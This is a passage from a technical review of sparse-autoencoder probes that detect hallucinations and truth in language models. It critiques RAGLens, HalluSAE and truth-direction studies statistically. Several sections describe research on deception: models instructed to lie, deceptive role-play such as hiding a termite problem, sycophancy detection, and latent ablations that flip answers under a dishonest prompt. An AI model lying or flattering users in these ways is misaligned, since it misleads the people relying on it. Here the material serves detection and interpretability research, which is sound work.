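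Sentiment was an exception. With few labels, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes, apparently because the last token already summarises a review's sentiment and the other tokens add noise. An SAE probe on only the last token did better.

Tillman and Mossing tested generalisation only on harassment and violence, by moving between English and other languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat the last-token probes in all four. These results don't show how well an SAE probe for hallucinations would generalise.

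The SAE's advantage may come mainly from pooling information across the whole passage. The prompted probe also pools, but without an SAE, because its extra question makes the model gather relevant information from the whole passage at the last token. Adding an SAE to the prompted probe brought no substantial further gain, as we would expect if both methods mainly collect evidence that the ordinary last-token probe misses.

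### A matched baseline without an SAE

A fair test of the SAE would keep the pooling and the classifier the same and change only the inputs. Xiong and colleagues come close in an appendix. They replace Llama-2-7B's SAE latents with the raw dimensions of its activations and keep the mutual-information ranking and the GAM, but they don't state how they pooled the raw dimensions. With many inputs, the two versions perform about equally well. As the number of inputs falls, the raw version gets worse faster, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. The project's web page, *RAGLens* (2026), also ties the latents' advantage over raw activations to "the compact-detector setting".

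The result is strong evidence that the SAE is not the source of RAGLens's high scores, because this method suits raw activations badly. It ranks raw dimensions one by one and fits a separate curve to each, which loses much of the information they carry jointly. Tillman and Mossing also found that max pooling helped SAE latents but lowered performance on raw activations. If raw dimensions still perform as well as SAE latents under these conditions, a method designed for raw activations might do better than the SAE.

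Ten SAE latents beat ten raw dimensions partly because the latents are the best ten of 131,072, while the dimensions are the best ten of 4,096. A linear probe can use all 4,096 dimensions, so it is a better baseline for accuracy than a short list of them. Using only a few latents does make a detector easier for a person to inspect.

A better rival follows from what RAGLens computes. The max-pooled pre-activation of latent i is

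max over t of (wᵢ·hₜ + bᵢ).

This applies a linear probe to every token and keeps only the highest score, which is also how Obeso and colleagues score entities. SAE training fixes wᵢ without labels, whereas a supervised detector can learn it. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) describes a supervised detector that projects each activation onto a smaller set of learned directions, takes the maximum along each direction over the answer, and applies a linear classifier to those maxima.

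Attention pooling can approximate max pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues used it with a single pair of vectors, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with several pairs, called heads. Suppose a head uses the direction w to score tokens and 5w to weight them. For three tokens with scores of 1, 3 and 2, the weights are proportional to e⁵, e¹⁵ and e¹⁰, so the middle token gets over 99% of the weight and the head outputs 2.99, very close to the maximum of 3. Larger multiples of w bring the output arbitrarily close to the maximum. A probe with many heads can therefore approximate a linear classifier on many max-pooled pre-activations, and training can also adjust their directions to fit the labels.

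Mean pooling is a simpler option. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the activations over the answer tokens, compresses the average and fits a logistic regression, which reduces to a single dot product after training. Averaging dilutes a brief signal, so mean pooling alone would be too weak a baseline for RAGLens.

In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, comparing against attention-pooled probes removed more than half of the wins that max pooling had given SAE probes. Few of their datasets concern truth and none resembles RAGTruth, so the result doesn't settle the question for RAGLens. It does show that a last-token probe is an inadequate baseline, and Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes based on a comparison with that baseline. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by applying the same four pooling methods (mean, maximum,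 last token and a softmax-weighted sum) to both linear and SAE probes. It also compares them with attention probes.

The most informative experiment for RAGLens would use the same GAM with three sets of max-pooled directions: the SAE's, directions learned from the labels, and the best 1,000 of 131,072 random ones. The random set matters because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random directions did almost as well as normal ones in sparse probing. If random directions also scored almost as well as the SAE's here, RAGLens's scores would be due to pooling, selection and the GAM.

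## Choosing latents by their effect on the wrong answer: HalluSAE

RAGLens selects latents whose values carry information about the label. HalluSAE, a preprint that Chen and colleagues released in April 2026, selects latents that push the model's next-token prediction away from the right answer and towards a wrong one. If this works, the detector monitors part of the cause of an error, not just something that accompanies it. Chen and colleagues claim that HalluSAE outperformed every other method they tested, both on data like the training data and on a different dataset.

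### From 42 layers to 100 latents

Chen and colleagues use one SAE with 131,072 latents for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers (numbered 0 to 41), about 5.5 million latents in total. They narrow these down to 100 in two stages, then train a classifier in a third.

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues choose which layers to use. At each layer ℓ, they average the latent values of correct answers to get f̄_ℓ. They then give every answer an "energy" that grows with the distance ‖f_ℓ − f̄_ℓ‖ between its latent values f_ℓ and that average, and subtract the mean energy of correct answers from the mean energy of hallucinated ones. The difference stays near zero up to layer 22, rises from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, and then levels off. They compare this to a phase transition in physics and keep layers 23 to 35.

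Activations usually get longer with depth, so the distances between them grow too, which may be a simpler explanation for the rise. Aiersilan cancelled this growth by dividing the distance between the average true and false activations by the spread within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off where probes did best.

Latents from layers with a small energy difference can also help detect hallucinations. When Chen and colleagues took their 100 latents from layers 0 to 12, the classifier still had an AUROC of 0.81 on their main dataset.

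The second stage, contrastive direct logit attribution, picks the latents. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The model computes it, roughly, as the dot product of the final activation with a vector u for that token. Latent i adds fᵢdᵢ to the activation, where fᵢ is its value and dᵢ its decoder direction. Its attribution score is its direct contribution to the wrong token's logit minus its direct contribution to the right token's:

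Cᵢ = fᵢ dᵢ·(u_wrong − u_right).

Suppose the right answer is "Edison" and the wrong one is "Tesla", and that activations have only two dimensions, with u_wrong = (0.5, 0.2) and u_right = (0.1, 0.4). Two latents are active:

| Latent | Value | Direction | Added to "Tesla" | Added to "Edison" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

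For latent B, the difference between the token vectors is (0.4, −0.2), its dot product with (0.8, −0.6) is 0.44, and multiplying by 5 gives 2.2. Latent A might represent inventors in general, since it raises both names. Latent A would rank first if the score counted only the wrong token, but B does more to make the model prefer "Tesla". Other things being equal, B multiplies the odds of "Tesla" over "Edison" by e^2.2, or about 9, while A multiplies them by about 2.2.

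Chen and colleagues need to know the right and wrong tokens only when they select latents. The finished detector uses just the latents' values.

HalluSAE calls the selected latents causal, but direct attribution only estimates a latent's effect. It ignores what later layers do with the latent's contribution, and a latent at layer 23 has 18 layers after it. Removing or strengthening each latent would measure its actual effect, but the paper mentions such interventions only as a promising direction.

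In the third stage, they rescale the 100 latents to the same mean and variance and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It minimises

‖w‖₁ + C × (the sum of the logistic losses),

with C = 0.1. A small C makes the penalty relatively strong. They chose it by cross-validation from 20 candidates.

The researchers estimate that running the model with the detector takes 2.3 times the normal computing resources. The SAEs add 0.8 times the normal level and the classifier adds 0.5. A classifier with 100 weights needs only 100 multiplications, so its arithmetic can't account for the 0.5. Computing only the 100 selected latents would also avoid most of what the SAEs add.

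### Results on HaluEval and TriviaQA

Chen and colleagues train on 1,440 answers to HaluEval questions and test on another 360. They also test, without further training, on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. Half of the answers in each set are hallucinated. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference, and a human expert reviewed the label.

The answers appear to be Gemma's own, since the labelling prompt is written for GPT-4o to check Gemma's response. This makes the test more realistic than one using HaluEval's supplied false answers. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that those false answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14, so a detector could do well by measuring length. Chen and colleagues say they balanced their data for length.

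Whether the model wrote the answers can greatly affect a probe's score. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) trained a probe on how Llama-3.3-70B's activations change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

The table gives the AUROC of Chen and colleagues' detector and some of its rivals:

| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA | Change |
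|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 | −0.124 |
| HaloScope | 0.844 | 0.789 | −0.054 |
| SAPLMA | 0.791 | 0.643 | −0.148 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 | +0.091 |

HalluSAE has the highest score on both datasets, but its score fell more than twice as much as HaloScope's when the dataset changed (last column). This suggests that Chen and colleagues are wrong to claim that SAE latents are more robust to such a change. TriviaQA doesn't seem to be harder in general, because semantic entropy, which needs no training labels, did better there. The test of transfer is also fairly mild, since both datasets consist of short answers to factual questions.

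### How much of the lead could be chance

Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, but a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUROC, A, from the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, n₁ and n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For HalluSAE on HaluEval, A is 0.9286 and n₁ and n₀ are both 180. These values give an A² of 0.862, a Q₁ of 0.867 and a Q₂ of 0.894, so the standard error is about 0.014. On TriviaQA, with 2,000 answers of each kind, the standard error is about 0.007.

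HalluSAE leads HaloScope by 0.085 on HaluEval. HaloScope's standard error is about 0.021, and if the two scores were independent, the lead would be 3.4 times the standard error of the difference between them. The particular choice of test answers is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

On TriviaQA, the lead is 0.015, or 1.5 standard errors under the same assumption, with a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.035. But both detectors scored the same answers, so their AUROCs may be correlated, and a correlation above about 0.41 would make the lead statistically significant.

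Even a significant result would apply only to these two trained classifiers, because the formula doesn't cover the variation from retraining them on a different sample. The TriviaQA result therefore supports only the conclusion that the SAE detector is about as good as this version of HaloScope on new questions.

The HaluEval score may also be slightly too high because Chen and colleagues seem to have used the test answers when picking the layers. Their plot of energy differences covers 900 hallucinated and 900 correct answers, which is the whole dataset. They got nearly the same layers when they resampled the data, so the effect is probably small.

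### Numbers that disagree

The preprint gives different results for what look like the same experiments:

| Latents | Measure | One value | Another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, layers 23–35 | Accuracy, HaluEval | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 100, layers 23–35 | Accuracy, TriviaQA | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| 100, layers 23–35 | AUROC, TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| 420, all layers | AUROC, HaluEval | 0.91 | 0.85 |

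The appendix again gives 0.85 for all layers and confirms that contrastive attribution selected those latents, but it doesn't explain the 0.91. The comparison that gives 0.91 is meant to vary only the layers, so it presumably used the same selection method. Random selection can't explain the difference, because 420 random latents scored only 0.63.

The discrepancy affects how useful the energy stage appears. Restricting the search to layers 23 to 35 raises the HaluEval score to 0.93. That is a gain of 0.08 if the score for all layers is 0.85, but a gain of only 0.02, close to the sampling error, if it is 0.91. On TriviaQA, the gain is 0.01 to 0.02 either way.

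Chen and colleagues report two AUROCs for HalluSAE on TriviaQA, 0.804 in the main result and 0.840 in an appendix comparison with random latents. They don't explain the difference of 0.036, which is more than twice HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope.

The size of the HaluEval test set is also uncertain. The main text gives 1,440 training answers and 360 test answers. The appendix gives 1,260 training answers, and its test set has 270 answers in some places and 360 in others. The reported accuracy of 82.81% doesn't match a whole number of correct predictions for either test size, so it could be an average over several runs. With 270 test answers, the standard error of the main score would be about 0.016 instead of 0.014.

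### Whether the SAE explains the lead

Chen and colleagues attribute their detector's lead over HaloScope partly to SAE latents, which they say separate concepts that raw activations mix together.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, designed their method for answers without labels. They centre the activations and find the k directions v₁ to vₖ along which the activations vary most. Each answer then gets the score

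ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ(h·vⱼ)²,

where σⱼ, a singular value, measures how much the activations vary along direction vⱼ. An answer far from the centre gets a high score and counts as a probable hallucination. The researchers train a small neural network on these guessed labels, using 100 labelled examples only to choose settings such as the layer. With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.774 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA it was 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on real labels.

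The "HaloScope" in Chen and colleagues' comparison is a different detector. According to their appendix, it is a neural network trained on 1,260 labelled answers, and its input is the raw activations of six layers between 30 and 40. That makes 21,504 inputs and about 11 million weights, so the network could easily overfit. A simpler classifier on the same activations might do better.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested another version of HaloScope, which uses no labels and scores each answer by how poorly a few main directions reconstruct its activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.51 on TruthfulQA and 0.67 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, while SAPLMA scored 0.75 and 0.91. Chen and colleagues found that HaloScope scored higher than SAPLMA, probably in large part because their version learned from labels.

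Their version of SAPLMA is more relevant to whether SAEs help. It is a linear probe on the raw activation at layer 35, the last of the 13 layers that HalluSAE uses. HalluSAE beats it by 0.137 on HaluEval and 0.161 on TriviaQA. But HalluSAE can combine information from 13 layers, and layer 35 may be a poor choice for a single probe. Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines on the same model did best at layer 20, although most of the tasks were unrelated to truth. Chen and colleagues don't report a linear probe on the raw activations of all 13 layers, or of the best single layer among them.

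One experiment in the HalluSAE paper suggests that the choice of layers explains much of the lead over HaloScope. When HalluSAE took its 100 latents from layers 29 to 41, close to the layers used by the paper's HaloScope baseline, it scored 0.88 on HaluEval and 0.78 on TriviaQA, compared with HaloScope's 0.844 and 0.789. The lead on HaluEval shrinks to about 0.04, or 1.3 standard errors if the scores are independent, and the lead on TriviaQA disappears.

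The method of selecting latents also makes a difference:

| Selection method, layers 23–35 | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token minus right token | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Wrong token only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Right token only | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Attribution clearly beats random selection. Subtracting the correct token's logit helps on HaluEval but adds only 0.01 on TriviaQA. All four rows use SAE latents, so they can't show whether an SAE is necessary. None of them selects latents with an ordinary supervised method, such as keeping those with the largest difference in means, so they also can't show whether a latent's effect on the answer is a better guide than its correlation with the label.

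Like RAGLens, HalluSAE lacks a comparison with a matched detector that doesn't use an SAE. Attribution works for any list of directions, so Chen and colleagues could use it to pick the best 100 from a set of random directions. They could also fit a strongly regularised logistic regression to the 46,592 raw values from layers 23 to 35.

### Latents for particular mistakes

Chen and colleagues describe four latents associated with specific kinds of error. One is active when Gemma wrongly answers "1993", and another when it shifts a number, for example by adding four years. A third is associated with confusions within a field, such as Tesla for Edison, and a fourth with confusions between other famous people, such as Jobs for Gates. For each latent, at least nine of the ten answers that activated it most were hallucinated. This high rate is less surprising given that the researchers chose these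 four from the top 50 partly because their strongest examples were hallucinations.

The latent for "1993" shows a possible weakness of the method. Attribution tends to select latents that make particular tokens more likely. A latent that just promotes "1993" would predict errors well in a dataset where that year is usually wrong, but it would cause false alarms wherever 1993 is the right answer. If many of the 100 latents work this way, that could help explain why HalluSAE lost so much on TriviaQA. The latent for shifted numbers fits this explanation less well, since the wrong token changes from one question to the next.

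*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* provides some evidence for this concern. It adapts HalluSAE to multiple-choice questions on two smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using two fixed layers per model instead of the energy stage. It then checks whether each latent depends on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, or features of the text such as its length. A latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of the four measures. Of the latents with non-zero weights in the adapted detector, 95.5% failed.

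The test is strict, because 59% of all latents would fail it if the four measures were independent. In a multiple-choice test, the right and wrong answer tokens are letters, so attribution will find latents for letters. Chen and colleagues' questions have no option letters, but attribution could find latents for names and years in the same way.

The adapted detector predicted errors, and intervening on its latents at the last token of the prompt greatly changed the model's preference between the right and wrong options. But the interventions did not significantly increase the number of wrong answers that the model corrected.

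### Competition between latents

*Ghost Tracks*, a report from an ICML 2026 workshop, looks for competition between latents instead of a fixed list of harmful ones. It links SAE latents across layers and follows several candidate meanings at once. In correct answers, one candidate tends to dominate, while in hallucinations several become active for a time with none clearly dominating. The most useful signals were the entropy of the candidates' strengths and the strongest candidate's lead over the second. For example, shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an entropy of 0.92 bits and a lead of 70 percentage points, whereas shares of 40%, 30% and 30% give 1.57 bits and 10 points.

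On HaluEval's question-answering data, the detector's AUROC was 0.903 for Phi-2, 0.722 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and correlational. If they used the answers supplied with HaluEval, the difference in length between correct and hallucinated answers could account for part of even the best score. Aiersilan's linear probes were nearly perfect on such answers, though with larger models.

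## How closely SAE latents match truth directions

A latent that promotes "1993" can help HalluSAE detect errors even if it is unrelated to truth in general. SAEs may also learn a more general representation of truth. Researchers can look for one by comparing latents with truth directions, which supervised probes learn from labelled true and false statements. If a latent matched a truth direction, the SAE would have found that direction without labels. The comparison is difficult because supervised methods disagree about the direction, and because a latent can match it in one respect but not in others.

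### Directions that change the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth directions affect a model's behavior. They gave LLaMA-2 models several statements translating Spanish words, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a new statement without a verdict. When the new statement was false, they added the truth direction to the activations at its end, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict didn't change, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

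For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.85 on LLaMA-2-13B, compared with only 0.33 for the logistic regression direction, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. On the 70B model, the effects were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61.

However, a large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a difference-of-means direction to probable and improbable text, with no truth labels, and that direction had an effect of 0.70 on the 13B model. In the Spanish dataset, true statements are nearly always more probable than false ones, so the test can't fully separate truth from probability.

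The truth direction also depends on the layer. In early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the one for their negations. The two become perpendicular in later layers and finally align. Each SAE is trained on one layer, so its latents may fail to match a general truth direction because the model has not yet formed one there.

### Separating truth from negation

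Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with negation using two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the mean activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

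Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and all the means are zero. True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on these learns the direction (1, 2). But true negated statements lie at (1, −2) and score 1 − 4 = −3, while false negated ones score +3, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If t_P were as long as t_G, true and false negated statements would get the same score. When the training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-sensitive parts cancel and the difference of means points along t_G.

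On Llama-3-8B, the general truth direction, t_G, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the two-direction model predicts. Adding German statements, or statements with "and" or "or", did not reveal a third direction of similar importance.

Their detector, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), first learns t_G, then a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences. It projects each activation onto these two directions, without using t_P, and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. The projection onto the second direction lets the detector use a different threshold for negated sentences.

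TTPD had no advantage on new topics, where it was 93.9% accurate and ordinary logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. It outperformed logistic regression on texts that differed more from the training data. Bürger and colleagues had Llama-3-8B play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem, and a person sorted its replies into lies and truthful answers. TTPD classified 93.8% of the 104 clear cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for the difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. The roles encouraged these lies, so the result provides little evidence about errors that a model makes because it lacks knowledge.

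Together, t_G and t_P account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, even though the statements were chosen to vary in truth. An SAE could therefore reconstruct these activations quite well while representing truth poorly. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the probe did not work on other topics. An SAE may contain latents for such topic-specific signals even if it has none for truth in general.

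Even TTPD can give different directions from the same data, depending on which version is used. Bürger and colleagues find t_G by predicting activations from truth labels, which amounts to taking a difference of means. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes the method as predicting labels from activations, which corrects for correlations between dimensions, as linear discriminant analysis does.

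One plausible reason for a model to represent truth is that doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements usually appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Recognising that one statement is false therefore helps the model predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

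### Three ways to match

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures of similarity between latents. Direction similarity is the cosine between their decoder directions. Firing similarity measures how far they are active on the same inputs:

E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²]),

where fⱼ and fₖ are the latents' values and E is the average over inputs. Effect similarity compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution.

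Direction similarity and firing similarity can disagree completely. If one latent fires only on true statements about cities and another only on true translations, but both add the same direction to the activation, their direction similarity is 1 and their firing similarity is 0. Two latents that always fire together can also have perpendicular directions.

Suvorikova and colleagues also show how the similarity of two latents' effects would relate to their firing similarity and decoder directions if the rest of the model were linear. Effect similarity would equal firing similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. For example, a firing similarity of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.5 would give an effect similarity of 0.4. Latents with perpendicular decoder directions could therefore have similar effects if later layers mapped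 both directions to the same change in output, but only if the latents often fired together.

A latent can match a probe in its direction, its values across inputs, or its effect on the model's answer. The probe's direction is w, its value is the score it gives each input, and its effect is how the answer changes when w is removed from the activation. A latent whose decoder direction is close to w may rarely fire, and a latent whose values track the probe's score may have no effect on the answer.

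### How much similarity chance produces

The cosine similarity of the truth direction w and a latent's direction d is w·d / (‖w‖ ‖d‖). A latent's value is never negative, so a latent for false statements would point against w. A search should therefore include large negative cosines too.

In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B. But someone looking for the best match in a dictionary of M latents is choosing from many candidates. The largest cosine among M random directions is roughly

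√(2 ln M / n).

For 131,072 latents, this gives √(2 × 11.78 / 3,584) ≈ 0.08. A best match of 0.08 would therefore not be evidence that the SAE has learned anything about truth.

The real chance level is probably higher, because neither activations nor the directions that SAEs and probes learn from them are spread evenly over all dimensions. If those directions effectively used only 500 dimensions, the same formula would give 0.22. A better baseline would be the similarity between a probe trained on shuffled labels and its closest latent.

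The match can be weak even when the cosine is well above chance. If the cosine is 0.3, the latent's direction accounts for 0.3² = 9% of the squared length of w, and the component of w perpendicular to that direction accounts for the other 91%.

### Cosines in the answerability study

Heindrich and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their detectors of unanswerable questions. The ten linear probes, each trained on a different sample of SQuAD, were closely similar to one another. The best single SAE latents were only slightly similar to the probes, and even less similar to one another. The latent that detected unanswerable questions best was also the most similar to the probes, but the similarity was still low.

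They used each latent's encoder weights rather than its decoder direction. This suits their detectors, since the encoder weights determine when a latent fires. The decoder direction is the right choice for splitting a probe's score among latents, because it determines what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

The probes' close resemblance is surprising because their accuracy on new datasets varied widely from one training sample to another. Evidently, a small difference in direction can have a large effect on new data. When two directions of equal length have a cosine of 0.9, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is still almost half its length (√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44). If the new questions vary mostly along that perpendicular part, the two probes can rank them very differently. The probes' thresholds may also have differed.

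Combinations of latents resembled the probes more closely as the researchers increased the number of latents from one to five. They call this weak evidence that a probe learns a specialised direction made up of more general SAE features. It is weak because some increase is almost inevitable. If five latents are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe, their best combination has a cosine of √5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22, even if the latents are random directions. The latents and the probes also came from the same labels, which further increases their similarity. A useful control would compare the increase with that for five latents chosen for an unrelated task.

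### Splitting a probe's score among latents

A probe that matches no single latent may still be a sum of many. Since an SAE approximates the activation as h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec, the probe's score is exactly

w·h = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + w·ε,

where ε is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each latent contributes its value multiplied by its alignment with the probe, w·dᵢ.

Alignment alone can therefore be a poor measure of how much a latent contributes. On average, a latent with an alignment of 0.9 and a mean value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a mean value of 4 contributes 1.2, over 13 times as much.

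A latent can add a lot to the average score without helping to classify statements. If the second latent has a value of 4 on both true and false statements, it adds 1.2 to every score. A latent's effect on the gap between the classes' mean scores is the difference between its mean values on true and false statements, multiplied by its alignment. If the second latent's mean is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, it widens that gap by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

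The error term can contribute more to a probe's score than all the latents together. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a published probe for deceptive code on Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction preserved 26% of the probe's score, and the other 74% came from the error. Removing 50 latents chosen to account for the score changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but 2.1% on the original activations. Before using latents to explain a truth probe, it makes sense to check how much of the probe's score survives reconstruction.

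The latents that a truth probe depends on also vary with how the probe is fitted. On Gemma 2 9B, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for truth at several regularisation strengths. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 latents with the largest weights changed. About 23 of the unregularised probe's top 30 remained under weak regularisation, 18 under a stronger setting and only 4 under the strongest. Their main experiment used t_G, which has no regularisation setting.

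### Latents that change when the model is told to lie

That experiment builds on a setup that Long, Fu and colleagues used in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). They asked chat models to judge statements with one word, "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. Linear probes could predict the model's answer from its activations under all three prompts.

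Long and colleagues then compared the average latent values under honest, neutral and dishonest prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honest and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer, while the dishonest average diverged sharply from them between layers 10 and 16. At each layer, they also identified the two latents whose mean value changed most between the honest and dishonest prompts. Some of these latents were active almost exclusively under one of the two instructions.

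They describe these latents as a compact "honesty subspace", but the selection method tends to find latents that respond to the instruction rather than to the truth of the statement. Suppose a latent has a value of 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones under the honest prompt, and the reverse under the dishonest prompt. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its mean is 2 under both prompts, so the method would not select it even though its response to truth has reversed. A latent that just responds to the word "dishonest" would go from 0 to 4 on every statement and rank near the top. To find latents for truth, the method would have to compare true and false statements within each prompt.

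Long and colleagues did not remove or strengthen any latents, so their results concern firing patterns only.

### Removing latents that match a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues tested effects directly in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with the dishonest prompt, which instructs the model to lie. They used 1,600 statements from Bürger and colleagues' datasets and an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 20. The probe was t_G, which still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

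One ranking ordered the latents by the size of their alignment with the probe, |w·d|. The other used the gradient of the model's answer, meaning how much the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" would change if a latent's value rose slightly. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.61 expected by chance.

The researchers then subtracted selected latents' contributions from the activation and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that the edits had broken it.

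The ordering held across five resamples of the data. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The comparison also favors the shared latents somewhat, because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer.

Further comparisons, each with 16 latents, show that influence on the answer is not the whole explanation:

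| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and value | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first row comes from an optimiser that selected a small set of latents whose contributions, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), reproduce the probe's score. It used no information about the model's answers, yet the latents it selected changed those answers most. The probe's direction is a useful guide to the latents that matter, as long as the method also accounts for how strongly each one fires. Removing t_G flipped 18.1% of the answers, hardly more than removing these 16 latents. So the title's contrast between decodability and causality applies to a way of ranking latents, not to the truth direction as a whole.

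Tiwari and colleagues say the most aligned latents have a weak effect because alignment ignores whether a latent fires. That can't fully explain the result, because removing these latents took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared latents, so at least some of them were firing strongly. Their effects may also cancel out. The ranking ignores the sign of the alignment, so the top 16 may include both latents that raise the probe's score and latents that lower it, and removing both kinds at once would change little.

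Like the alignment ranking, the gradient ranking ignores whether a latent is active, and a latent with a large gradient has no effect when its value is zero. A fairer version would multiply the gradient by the latent's value, much as HalluSAE's attribution score does, and might find influential latents without using the probe.

The flips did not make the model honest, since accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0% in a test on 800 statements. In that test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The flips affected 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers. The high number of "True" answers also means that the model was mostly answering "True" regardless of the statement, rather than lying consistently.

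The fall in accuracy is some evidence that the latents carry information about truth. It implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one, so at least 70 of the flipped statements must have been true ones that the model had called true. If the latents only promoted the word "True", false statements should have flipped about as often. But an edit can act on truth-related latents and still make answers worse, as happened when Vicentino removed 200 latents on Qwen.

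Tiwari and colleagues note that the main results come from one model, layer, SAE and type of task. All the statements used the dishonest prompt, so different latents might matter when the model tries to answer correctly. The effect also varied widely between datasets. Removing the shared latents flipped 24% of the answers on affirmative statements about Spanish translations but none on those about animal classes. The model was judging statements it was given, so the experiment doesn't show which latents influence a false claim that the model writes by mistake.

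### A truth direction fitted to latents

Another option is to skip the matching and train a truth probe directly on the latents. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) did this in *The Hypocrisy Gap* to detect sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. They asked models neutral questions about whether a claim was correct, took the latent values at the last token of the prompt, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Its weights form a sparse "truth direction" with one coordinate per latent instead of one per dimension of the activation.

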